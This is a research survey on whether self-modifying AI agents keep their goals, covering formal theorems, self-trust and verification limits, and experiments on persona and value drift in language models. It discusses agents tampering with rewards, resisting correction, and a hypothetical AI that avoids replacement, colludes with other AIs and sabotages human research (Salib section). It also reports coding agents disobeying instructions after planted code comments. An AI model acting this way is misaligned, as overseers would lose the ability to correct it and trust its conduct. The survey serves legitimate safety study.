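*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and looks for cases in which it fails. In the model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, as a chess move does. The other selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step, or directly selects its next policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An agent leaves itself unchanged by selecting the utility function or policy it already has.

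Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. A step n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as the present one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The model has three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate a later step k from the present step t. In the table, h is everything that has happened by step k, apart from the self-modifications.

| Agent | Value of step k | Who it expects to choose the actions |
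|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | γ^(k−t) × u_future(h), using the function it will have after that step | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | γ^(k−t) × u_present(h) | Its present policy |
| Realistic | γ^(k−t) × u_present(h) | Whatever policy it will have by then |

Each agent adds these values over all later steps and picks the plan with the highest expected total. Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent.

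*Theorem 14: hedonistic agents modify themselves.* Let u′ be the function that gives every history the top score of 1, and let π′ be the policy of always switching to u′. Then for every policy π and every history h,

V_he(π, h) ≤ V_he(π′, h) = 1/(1 − γ)

where V_he is the value that the hedonistic agent assigns to a policy. No plan can beat π′, because 1 is the highest possible score at every step.

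*Theorem 15: ignorant agents may modify themselves.* Suppose two policies, π and π̃, are identical except that after history h they install different policies for the next step. Then

V_ig(π, h) = V_ig(π̃, h)

The ignorant agent predicts its future as if it will always follow its current policy, so it doesn't account for the effects of choosing a new one. As a result, it may ruin itself by accident.

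*Theorem 16: realistic agents make only safe modifications.* Let Q_re(h, a) be the expected value, by the agent's original utility function, of taking action a after history h. If the agent's first policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic standard, then at every later step t,

Q_re(h, π_t(h)) = Q_re(h, π₁(h))

Whatever policy the agent has by step t, its choice is as good by the original goal as the choice of the first policy, π₁, would have been. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and now installs a policy that would do worse than π₁ in some situation that might arise. The agent foresees this and could have expected a higher score by installing π₁, so its choice was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

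Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original goal, since it uses that goal to choose. The theorem also shows that every policy such an agent might install does well by that goal. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which holds for ignorant agents too.

### The chess player with a bug

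Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its utility function is that reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command.

Some invented numbers show what each agent would do. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Good play earns 0.6 a step. After the change the agent no longer cares which moves it makes, and its careless play earns 0.1 a step. Counting from the step after the change, the agents compare these totals:

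| Agent | Value of changing the function | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Realistic | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to keep playing well. The realistic agent refuses for the same reason Gandhi would.

All three agents choose the option they calculate to be best, so skill at pursuing goals is not enough to make an agent keep them. The agent must also foresee the effects of changing its goals and judge those effects by its present goals. Whether any existing AI system works like one of these three agents is an empirical question.

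### What the guarantee assumes

The positive result, Theorem 16, holds under several conditions:

- The agent always takes the action with the highest expected value.
- It knows which of its actions would modify it, and how each modification would change its later behaviour.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes modifications, and the world does not react to them.
- It discounts the future by the same factor γ at every step.
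- Nobody else can modify it.

The third condition rules out most of Omohundro's exceptions. If enemies attack only agents that don't want revenge, the world is reacting to the agent's goals, and the theorem no longer applies. The second condition is demanding, because it is hard to predict how a complicated successor will behave. The theorem also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time. This makes the result stronger, because an agent with fewer opportunities to modify itself has fewer ways to go wrong.

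In this model, a utility function scores histories of actions and observations. This avoids the problem de Blanc studied, in which a goal becomes undefined when the agent's picture of the world improves. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't stop an agent with such a goal from tampering with its observations. The chess agent could change the chessboard program so that it gives high rewards for lost games, much as de Blanc's machine could warm its thermometer.

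The theorem also guarantees only that the agent's behaviour will stay the same, so its utility function could still change. If a realistic agent were certain that it would never see a checkers board, it could add a passion for checkers to its utility function, because this wouldn't affect its behaviour.

A realistic agent can still adapt to new circumstances. Its policy takes its whole history into account, so it can learn from experience and act differently as a result while following the same policy. Everitt and colleagues do not count such learning as self-modification. The agent can learn a great deal and still pursue its first goal, but only because the model keeps the goal separate from everything the agent learns. People who argue that stability is impossible deny that real agents have this separation.

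A realistic agent that protects its goal can also become worse at adapting. Everitt and colleagues describe three problems. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. If it occasionally tries unpromising actions to check its beliefs, it may remove this habit, because exploring usually lowers its expected score.

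### Small mistakes that grow

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied "ε-optimizers", whose choices may be worth up to ε less than the best available. They showed that the guarantee fails for these agents. By step t, the expected value of the agent's future can fall short of what its original policy would have achieved by as much as

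min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is that the agent discounts the future, so a loss of δ that begins at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent may overlook any loss worth less than ε today, so at step t it may overlook a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest loss possible.

In the chess example, careless play loses the agent 5 points (6 − 1). An agent with ε = 0.1 would not switch to careless play now, but it might arrange to switch in 38 steps, because the loss would then count today as only 0.9³⁸ × 5, or about 0.09. An agent that makes errors of the same size at every step but cannot modify itself is never more than 0.1 below the best it could do from that point on.

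The limit also applies to the average loss across everything that might happen. With the same numbers, an agent might accept a modification that has a 1% chance of losing all 10 possible points, since the expected loss is only 0.1 points.

Mistakes about facts or values are less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too much impatience. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the agent runs. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 points out of 10. The error doesn't grow because the agent never installs a successor that it expects to do worse by its slightly wrong function.

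These are worst cases, and although Tětek and colleagues constructed agents that come close to the limit, they do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. How much the result matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If it truly cares so little about the distant future, it has lost almost nothing by its own standards. If its designers added the discount factor only to make calculation easier, the agent may no longer do what they wanted after a few dozen steps.

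### Planning to overrule oneself

Tětek and colleagues also assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces value by the same factor. They note that no other rule based only on delay gives an agent consistent preferences over time. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that someone who discounts in any other way may make a plan and later want to abandon it, even if they have learned nothing new.

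Suppose an agent divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. It can choose 10 points on day 10 or 15 points on day 11.

| When it compares them | 10 points on day 10 | 15 points on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On day 0 the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward, but on day 10 it prefers the smaller one. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would compare 10 with 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 on day 10 and prefer to wait. On day 0 both values would be smaller by the same proportion, so it would prefer to wait then too.

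If the agent foresees on day 0 that it will change its mind, it has a reason to prevent the change. Strotz described two responses. The agent can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out. An agent that can edit itself can also install a rule that permanently keeps its day 0 discounting, dividing the value of a reward on day 10 by 11 and that of a reward on day 11 by 12. Its later self will then wait for the larger reward.

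The original rule is therefore not reflectively stable, since an agent that could replace it would do so. If the agent can't replace it, the rule stays the same, but the agent's preferences still change because the rule refers to "now", and the agent ends up doing what its earlier self wanted to prevent.

### The timing problem

Omohundro's argument implies that an agent would be irrational to give up a goal while it still has it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument relies only on the first. They argue that means-rationality does not forbid dropping a goal:

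1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While it still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve that goal by dropping it.
3. Once it has dropped the goal, it no longer needs to take any means to it.
4. So at no time does it fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

The exact form of the requirement matters here. Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, distinguishes two versions that are easy to confuse:

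- Wide: there is a reason to (take means M if you have end E).
- Narrow: if you have end E, there is a reason to take means M.

A woman who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train can satisfy the wide version either by training or by giving up the goal. Under the narrow version, she has a reason to train as long as she wants to run the marathon.

In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half finished. According to the timing argument, she was never irrational, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and had no reason to continue once it was gone.

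A natural reply is that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, knew it wouldn't be unless she kept that goal, and could have kept it with almost no effort. Likewise, if she had instead poured away the second day's paint on the first day, she would have made her mistake then, even though the wall was not due to be finished until the second.

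Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to get rid of means that one will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian got rid of her paint, she would fail on the second day at a goal she still had. Getting rid of the goal would not cause such a failure, because by then she would no longer have the goal of a blue wall.

Whether this answer works depends on what Marian wants. If she only wants to avoid failing at whatever she is trying to do at the time, losing the goal doesn't conflict with that. But if she wants the wall to be blue, a half-painted wall is a bad result by her standards on the first day, whatever she thinks of it on the second. Gandhi refuses the pill for a similar reason. He objects to people dying, not to his own failure at non-violence. So the reply to the timing argument seems right for an agent that cares about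 the state of the world.

The timing argument still limits what Omohundro can claim. It concerns what a rational agent may do, rather than what agents will do, and is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Theorem 16 does not refute the argument either, because Everitt and colleagues define the realistic agent as one that judges the future by its present utility function, but do not prove that every rational agent must do so.

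Parfit's young Russian judges the future this way. He can't ensure that he will keep his ideals, so he secures the result he now wants because of them.

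## Can an agent be sure that its successor will share its goals?

Gandhi could refuse the pill because he knew what it did. The theorem about realistic agents similarly assumes that an agent knows how each change to itself would affect its later behaviour. But an agent that wants to become more capable may be more like someone offered an unlabelled pill that will make him cleverer. Even if he wants to keep his values, he can't protect them unless he can tell what the pill would do to them.

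A very cautious agent might accept a successor only if it had a mathematical proof that the successor was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 paper and called them "tiling" agents, because each one approves building another much like itself, as tiles repeat across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky explains why testing might not be enough. If every change carries its own small risk of disaster, the risks accumulate. An agent with a 1% chance of losing its goal at each change has a 37% chance of still having it after 100 changes, and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. A proof adds no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

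### Löb's theorem

The difficulty with this plan comes from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let □φ mean "T can prove φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

The statement □φ → φ means that if T can prove φ, then φ is true. According to the theorem, T can prove this statement only when it can also prove φ itself, not for every φ as one might expect. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot "trust itself except when it already knows the answer".

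The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T can prove L, then φ", or □L → φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T can then carry out these steps:

1. If T can prove L, it can also prove □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T can prove L, it can also prove that it can, which is □L.
3. So if T can prove L, it can prove φ. In symbols, □L → □φ.
4. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
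5. This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves a contradiction. The theorem therefore implies that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent that needs proof cannot approve its equal

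Imagine a parent agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in T, that the action would achieve its goal. It considers building a child that has the same goal, follows the same rule and uses the same system T, but can think for longer. Let φ_b be the statement "action b would achieve the goal". The parent reasons:

1. The child will take action b only if it has proved φ_b in T. So if it takes b, then □φ_b.
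2. I can't predict which action the child will choose, since I am building it to find actions that I would miss.
3. So to show that the child will achieve the goal, I must prove □φ_b → φ_b for every action b that it might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, I can do this only for actions that I can already prove would achieve the goal.

The parent can therefore approve the child only after doing the work it wanted the child to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

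The problem arises even for actions that are obviously bad. Suppose the parent runs a factory and can prove that blowing it up would defeat its goal. To show that the child will never prove the opposite, the parent would have to prove that T is consistent, since an inconsistent T could prove both. The parent can't prove that T is consistent.

Here the parent and child have exactly the same values, but the parent still can't guarantee that the child is trustworthy. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent has the same problem with its own future behaviour.

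A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus axioms that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a child that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. But the descendant that uses T cannot approve any child. Starting at a higher level, even an infinite one, only postpones this, because every descending sequence of levels ends.

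The descendants would also be worse at mathematics. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones. For any given height, ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player eventually beats every hydra of that height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. The added axioms make that proof possible, so an agent that moves down a level loses results of this kind.

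### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain without weakening the agents, but both have strange side effects. In the first, they number the agents, and agent *n* may trust the next agent's proofs if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. An agent can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers, which prevents the forbidden kind of self-trust. But the agents must believe that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician does.

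The second way uses a number k whose value the agent never learns. If the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1, as long as k is above zero. A mathematician outside the system can show that k can be arbitrarily large. But the agent always has to allow that it might soon be unable to trust its successors, and it's unclear what k would mean to the agent.

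One can also restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, making it an assistant that proves theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. Weaver writes that the problem becomes "much harder" if the second agent may act.

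*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the account of belief instead. Step 2 of Löb's proof relies on the fact that if T can prove a statement, it can also prove that it can prove it. The corresponding rule for an agent is that if it believes something, it believes that it believes it. The paper describes agents that do not always satisfy this rule, and Löb's theorem does not hold for their beliefs. This would not help the parent and child above, because the rule for proofs in arithmetic is a mathematical fact that nobody can choose to drop.

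*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether an agent needs to prove that its reasoning is sound. People rely on their reasoning without such a proof, and revise it when experience contradicts it. An agent could likewise assume that T is sound and trust any proof in T, whoever found it. A commenter objected that the agent would then be using a larger system, T plus the belief that T is sound. It could trust agents that use only T, but not agents that share its extra belief, including itself. The author replied that the parent only needs to trust the child's proofs in T. The commenter still wanted to know what such an agent would do differently from the ones in the 2013 paper.

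Trusting a successor too easily causes a different failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever because each day it reasons that tomorrow's self will make sure the task gets done.

### Trusting without proof

Most real agents act on probabilities, and Löb's theorem does not apply to them in the same way. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, shows what self-trust can look like for such an agent. The paper defines a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Each probability can serve as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. These prices must not allow any trader with an efficient strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only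 a limited amount.

An inductor that meets this requirement learns to trust reliable sources. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy began to trust Ramanujan's other claims, including some whose proofs were too long for him to find. A parent agent needs this kind of confidence in a smarter child.

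The inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it now gives φ at least 95%, even if it had previously given φ a low probability. The exact version of this rule fails for some self-referential sentences, such as "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor learns that its later self will give this sentence 60%, then the sentence is false, and the inductor should now give it a probability near zero. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the inductor has only approximate information about its later probabilities.

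This guarantee holds only in the long run, the known method of building an inductor is very inefficient, and an inductor does not make decisions. The guarantee also covers beliefs rather than goals, so an agent could be sure that its later self will judge correctly which actions save lives without knowing whether that later self will want to save lives.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take goals into account. They say that an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means the agents do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in.

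In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete plan at the outset, with a response to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself, as long as the results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. For any plan with self-modification, some plan without it leads to the same outward behaviour, so the two are equally good. The researchers find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already decided everything has no later decisions to trust.

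An agent that decides one step at a time may have good reason to distrust itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing it is on its second turn. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other turn, it presses red on this one, so it may end up with $5. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

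Demski and colleagues also prove that a step-by-step agent will not want to modify itself if it has no coordination problems of this sort. Their other strong assumptions are that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They hope to relax the assumptions using logical induction, but have not yet worked out how to combine it with a good version of their decision theory.

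### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

An agent might also leave the decision to an automatic checker, such as a set of tests, that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Ideally, the checker would accept every improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checker that always finishes can do this for all programs.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the present program p scores 0. They then construct a candidate q that contains the checker's code and a description of q itself, which a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows to be possible. Given the input 0, q runs the checker on the proposal to replace p with q. It then does the opposite of what the checker expects:

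| Checker's verdict on q | Output of q | Score of q | The checker's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a change that was no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a genuine improvement |

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and can take at least two comparable values. How well a successor serves the present agent's goal could be such a score.

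Moser and colleagues also show that some apparent ways around their results fail. A checker that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time is impossible too. If one existed, an ordinary program could work through every sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict, which would always be right. Keeping the checker secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists. Searching a list of proposals for one improvement, rather than judging every proposal, fails for a similar reason. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about checkers is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs behave. Their theorems do not cover a checker that consults a person.

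A guarantee is possible again if the checker tests a limited number of proposals, each for a limited time. It can then try them all and pick one that scores better within the time limit. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole checking procedure inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows.

But the guarantee covers only the score that the checker measures. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which every change raises the measured score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

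| Changes so far | Tasks solved quickly | Tasks solved too slowly for the test | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version solves one more task quickly and fails one more task altogether. The checker can't detect the loss, because the earlier versions solved those tasks only after the time limit. This happens without anyone trying to fool the checker. Comparing the latest version with the original usually helps to detect gradual drift, but it doesn't help here because the latest version has the higher measured score. A longer test would reveal the problem, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally.

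### Keeping a goal without a guarantee

These theorems limit what an agent can verify about its successor, but they don't imply that its goals must change. Suppose a programmer replaces an agent with an exact copy every year. The hundredth copy has the same goal as the first, although none of them could have proved that its successor's decisions would be right.

A checker can also be designed never to accept a bad change, if missing some good ones is acceptable. The simplest such checker rejects everything. A more useful one accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the new version is better, as in the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any checker of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. An agent that used one would keep its goal but adapt less than it could. How much this matters depends on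 which improvements are missed. The agent might be able to prove that a faster way of sorting files gives the same results as the old one, but not that a new way of forming concepts is safe.

An agent's goal can last even if the agent isn't certain of keeping it at every step. If the first change has a 1% risk of destroying the goal, and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the agent has at least a 98% chance of keeping the goal forever. Checks such as votes among several copies of the agent might help reduce the risk, but it is an open question whether anyone could keep halving it with each change.

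It is also uncertain how much the logical results apply to real AI systems, which act without waiting for proofs. Yudkowsky concedes that the 2013 paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He argues, however, that someone who couldn't describe a perfect chess player even with unlimited computing power would be confused about chess and have no hope of building a practical chess program. A commenter was not persuaded and asked why the paper's model was more likely to be relevant than one based on the Chinese economy, which also improves itself.

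### Would an unsure agent refuse to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI that could not be sure of its successor's goals would have good reason not to create one. He reasons that people fear powerful AI because it may have goals that conflict with theirs, and that a less capable AI should fear a more capable one for the same reason. His argument challenges many accounts of the dangers of AI, which assume that a capable system would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

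An agent may find it hard to copy its goal into its successor. In Salib's example, engineers train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and it comes to care about bending metal. If it trains a better AI with the same rewards, the new one may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to care about casting, which the first AI would regard as a disaster. The first AI might not be able to copy its goal directly either, because what a trained system has learned to care about is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

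Researchers have seen systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key, in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to gain that ability before they know how to control the result. If so, progress should level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The argument does not apply to systems that people use as tools for improving AI.

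One objection is that being unsure whether an upgrade will preserve an agent's goals is not always a good reason to refuse it. Suppose a chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games without an upgrade. The upgrade has a 20% chance of preserving its love of chess. If that love survives, the robot will win 10,000 games, and if not, it will win none. It can therefore expect 2,000 wins on average by accepting. Salib acknowledges that some improvements, such as faster hardware, are also less likely to change an agent's goals.

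An agent that refuses every change to protect its goals may not be safe either. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next year has little to lose by building its own successor, even if that successor might not share its goals. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, for instance by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research. If they failed, an agent that had refused to change would keep its goals only until someone switched it off.

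## Do AI systems keep their values over long tasks and self-revision?

Salib's argument is about what an AI system would want if it could improve itself. Experiments with existing systems test only whether their values and character last through a long task or a rewriting of their own instructions. Nearly all of these systems are language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training sets a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that normally stay fixed afterward. The context, meaning the text the model is working from, changes during use. It includes the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the people who deploy the model.

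A model with fixed weights resembles the chess program in that the same context always produces the same probabilities for the next word. Most experiments therefore test how much a model's behaviour changes when its context changes. They measure three things that are easy to confuse: the model's tone and self-description, its obedience to instructions, and the values that its choices reveal. For example, a model can become chattier while still following instructions, or disobey an instruction because it conflicts with values that haven't changed.

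### Tone in long conversations

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real working sessions, mostly software projects, donated by 29 people. To question a model without disturbing its work, the researchers copied a session up to some point, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python and explain why. A second model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). The researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

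The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of the models shifted by at least 0.3 points. The shift did not build up over time. In one model followed through all 57 sessions, the shift had appeared by a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Transcripts from unrelated sessions and real transcripts in shuffled order had a similar effect. A reminder of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) restored the usual tone, but repeating the task's instructions worked about as well.

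The size of the shift is uncertain. Judges from five model families disagreed even about its average direction across the 57 sessions, although they agreed on which models shifted more. Most of the 23 models were continuing a transcript that a Claude model had written, so the result may not hold for a model's own work. Newer models are not always steadier. In a September 2026 update, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all. The shift was in tone and expressed preferences. When asked directly what they were, the models gave almost the same answers as before.

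Conversations between models can also settle into a characteristic style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a region typical of that model, which they call an attractor. When different models debated, they pulled each other towards their own attractors, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to a "spiritual bliss" of symbols and very few words.

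One of their tests for separate endings is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endings, and counts any score above 1 as separation. But the average distance already includes both models' spreads, so the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. Four of the eight models listed scored less than 2. Repeated debates, which ended in similar places, are better evidence.

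### Disobeying an instruction to keep a value

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, measured coding agents' choices by giving them a standing instruction that favoured one value over another and checking the code they wrote. In one version, the instruction was to pass on users' records with personal details intact, because this made the data more useful. In the reverse version, it was to anonymise them. Comments in the existing code, ranging from a colleague's tip to a warning about privacy auditors, urged the agent to do the opposite. Three models each did ten runs per version, with 12 tasks in each run.

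GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction to expose personal data when the comments appealed to privacy, but they almost never broke the instruction to protect it. In another test, agents were instructed to favour speed over an extra security check. Under pressure from the comments, GPT-5 mini was violating that instruction in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy more readily than usefulness.

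GPT-5 mini drifted badly from its instructions, but it kept choosing privacy and security throughout. A company that needs its instructions followed will care more about the drift, especially since anyone who can edit the code could add a fake security warning to turn the agent against its instructions.

However, the comments also gave the agents information, and an agent that reads about a failed privacy audit may conclude that its instructions are out of date. Some violations without any pressure seem to have been mistakes, because a second check for deliberate violations did not confirm them. All the values in the study were closely related to safety, so it is unknown whether agents would defend a value such as readable code as firmly.

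### When an assigned identity gives way

In February 2026, Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to a software fault. The program sent Paul's persona description only with the first message, although the later conversation remained in the context.

Fraile Navarro then recreated the fault. When the program sent the description with every message, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the description once and followed it with automated check-ins, 37 of 40 failed, and one check-in was as harmful as fifteen. But when a conversation with a person replaced the check-ins, Paul persisted in all 20 sessions. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions tested.

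Some failures did not show up in ordinary conversation. Eighteen agents seemed to have recovered after a user corrected them, but 17 of them identified themselves primarily as Claude when asked who they were. By comparison, all 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul.

Assigned values can fade in a similar way. In a test described in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers set a model's benevolence very high or very low at the start of a 100-turn conversation and never mentioned it again. In both cases the model's answers gradually moved back towards neutral.

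Whether this counts as stability depends on which identity is the starting point. If it is the Paul persona, the agent lost its identity, but if it is the identity that training gave the model, the agent returned to it after a disturbance. Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions fits the second reading well, with the weights as the fixed baseline and the persona as a temporary shock. A patient who has confided in Paul for months has reason to object to the change. But if someone had assigned the model the persona of a swindler, most people would be glad to see the default return.

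A strong default can still do harm when a model is meant to represent different people. In the simulations in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, personas tended to shift towards putting economic and physical security first, whichever model the researchers used. Many personas with moderate values also became more traditional.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write their own system prompts. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. There were three tasks, which were to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever the model liked. Each model did each task three times, for a total of 54 runs. The two Claude models stopped on their own every time, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped on its own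 in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let one of the others continue for 101 rounds.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power as a value. The wording was less stable. In 22 runs, a later prompt dropped at least one of four groups of terms (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) found in an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The text alone doesn't show whether the model had stopped valuing helpfulness or only stopped mentioning it.

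Stroganov also checked whether the rewriting changed behaviour. He had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement, then asked the model, under the old prompt, which answer was better. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. Its stated honesty lasted 101 rounds, but this was an easy test if the rewriting barely affected its answers. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version's answer eight times and the new one's three times, so by its earlier standards, its attempts to improve itself often made it worse.

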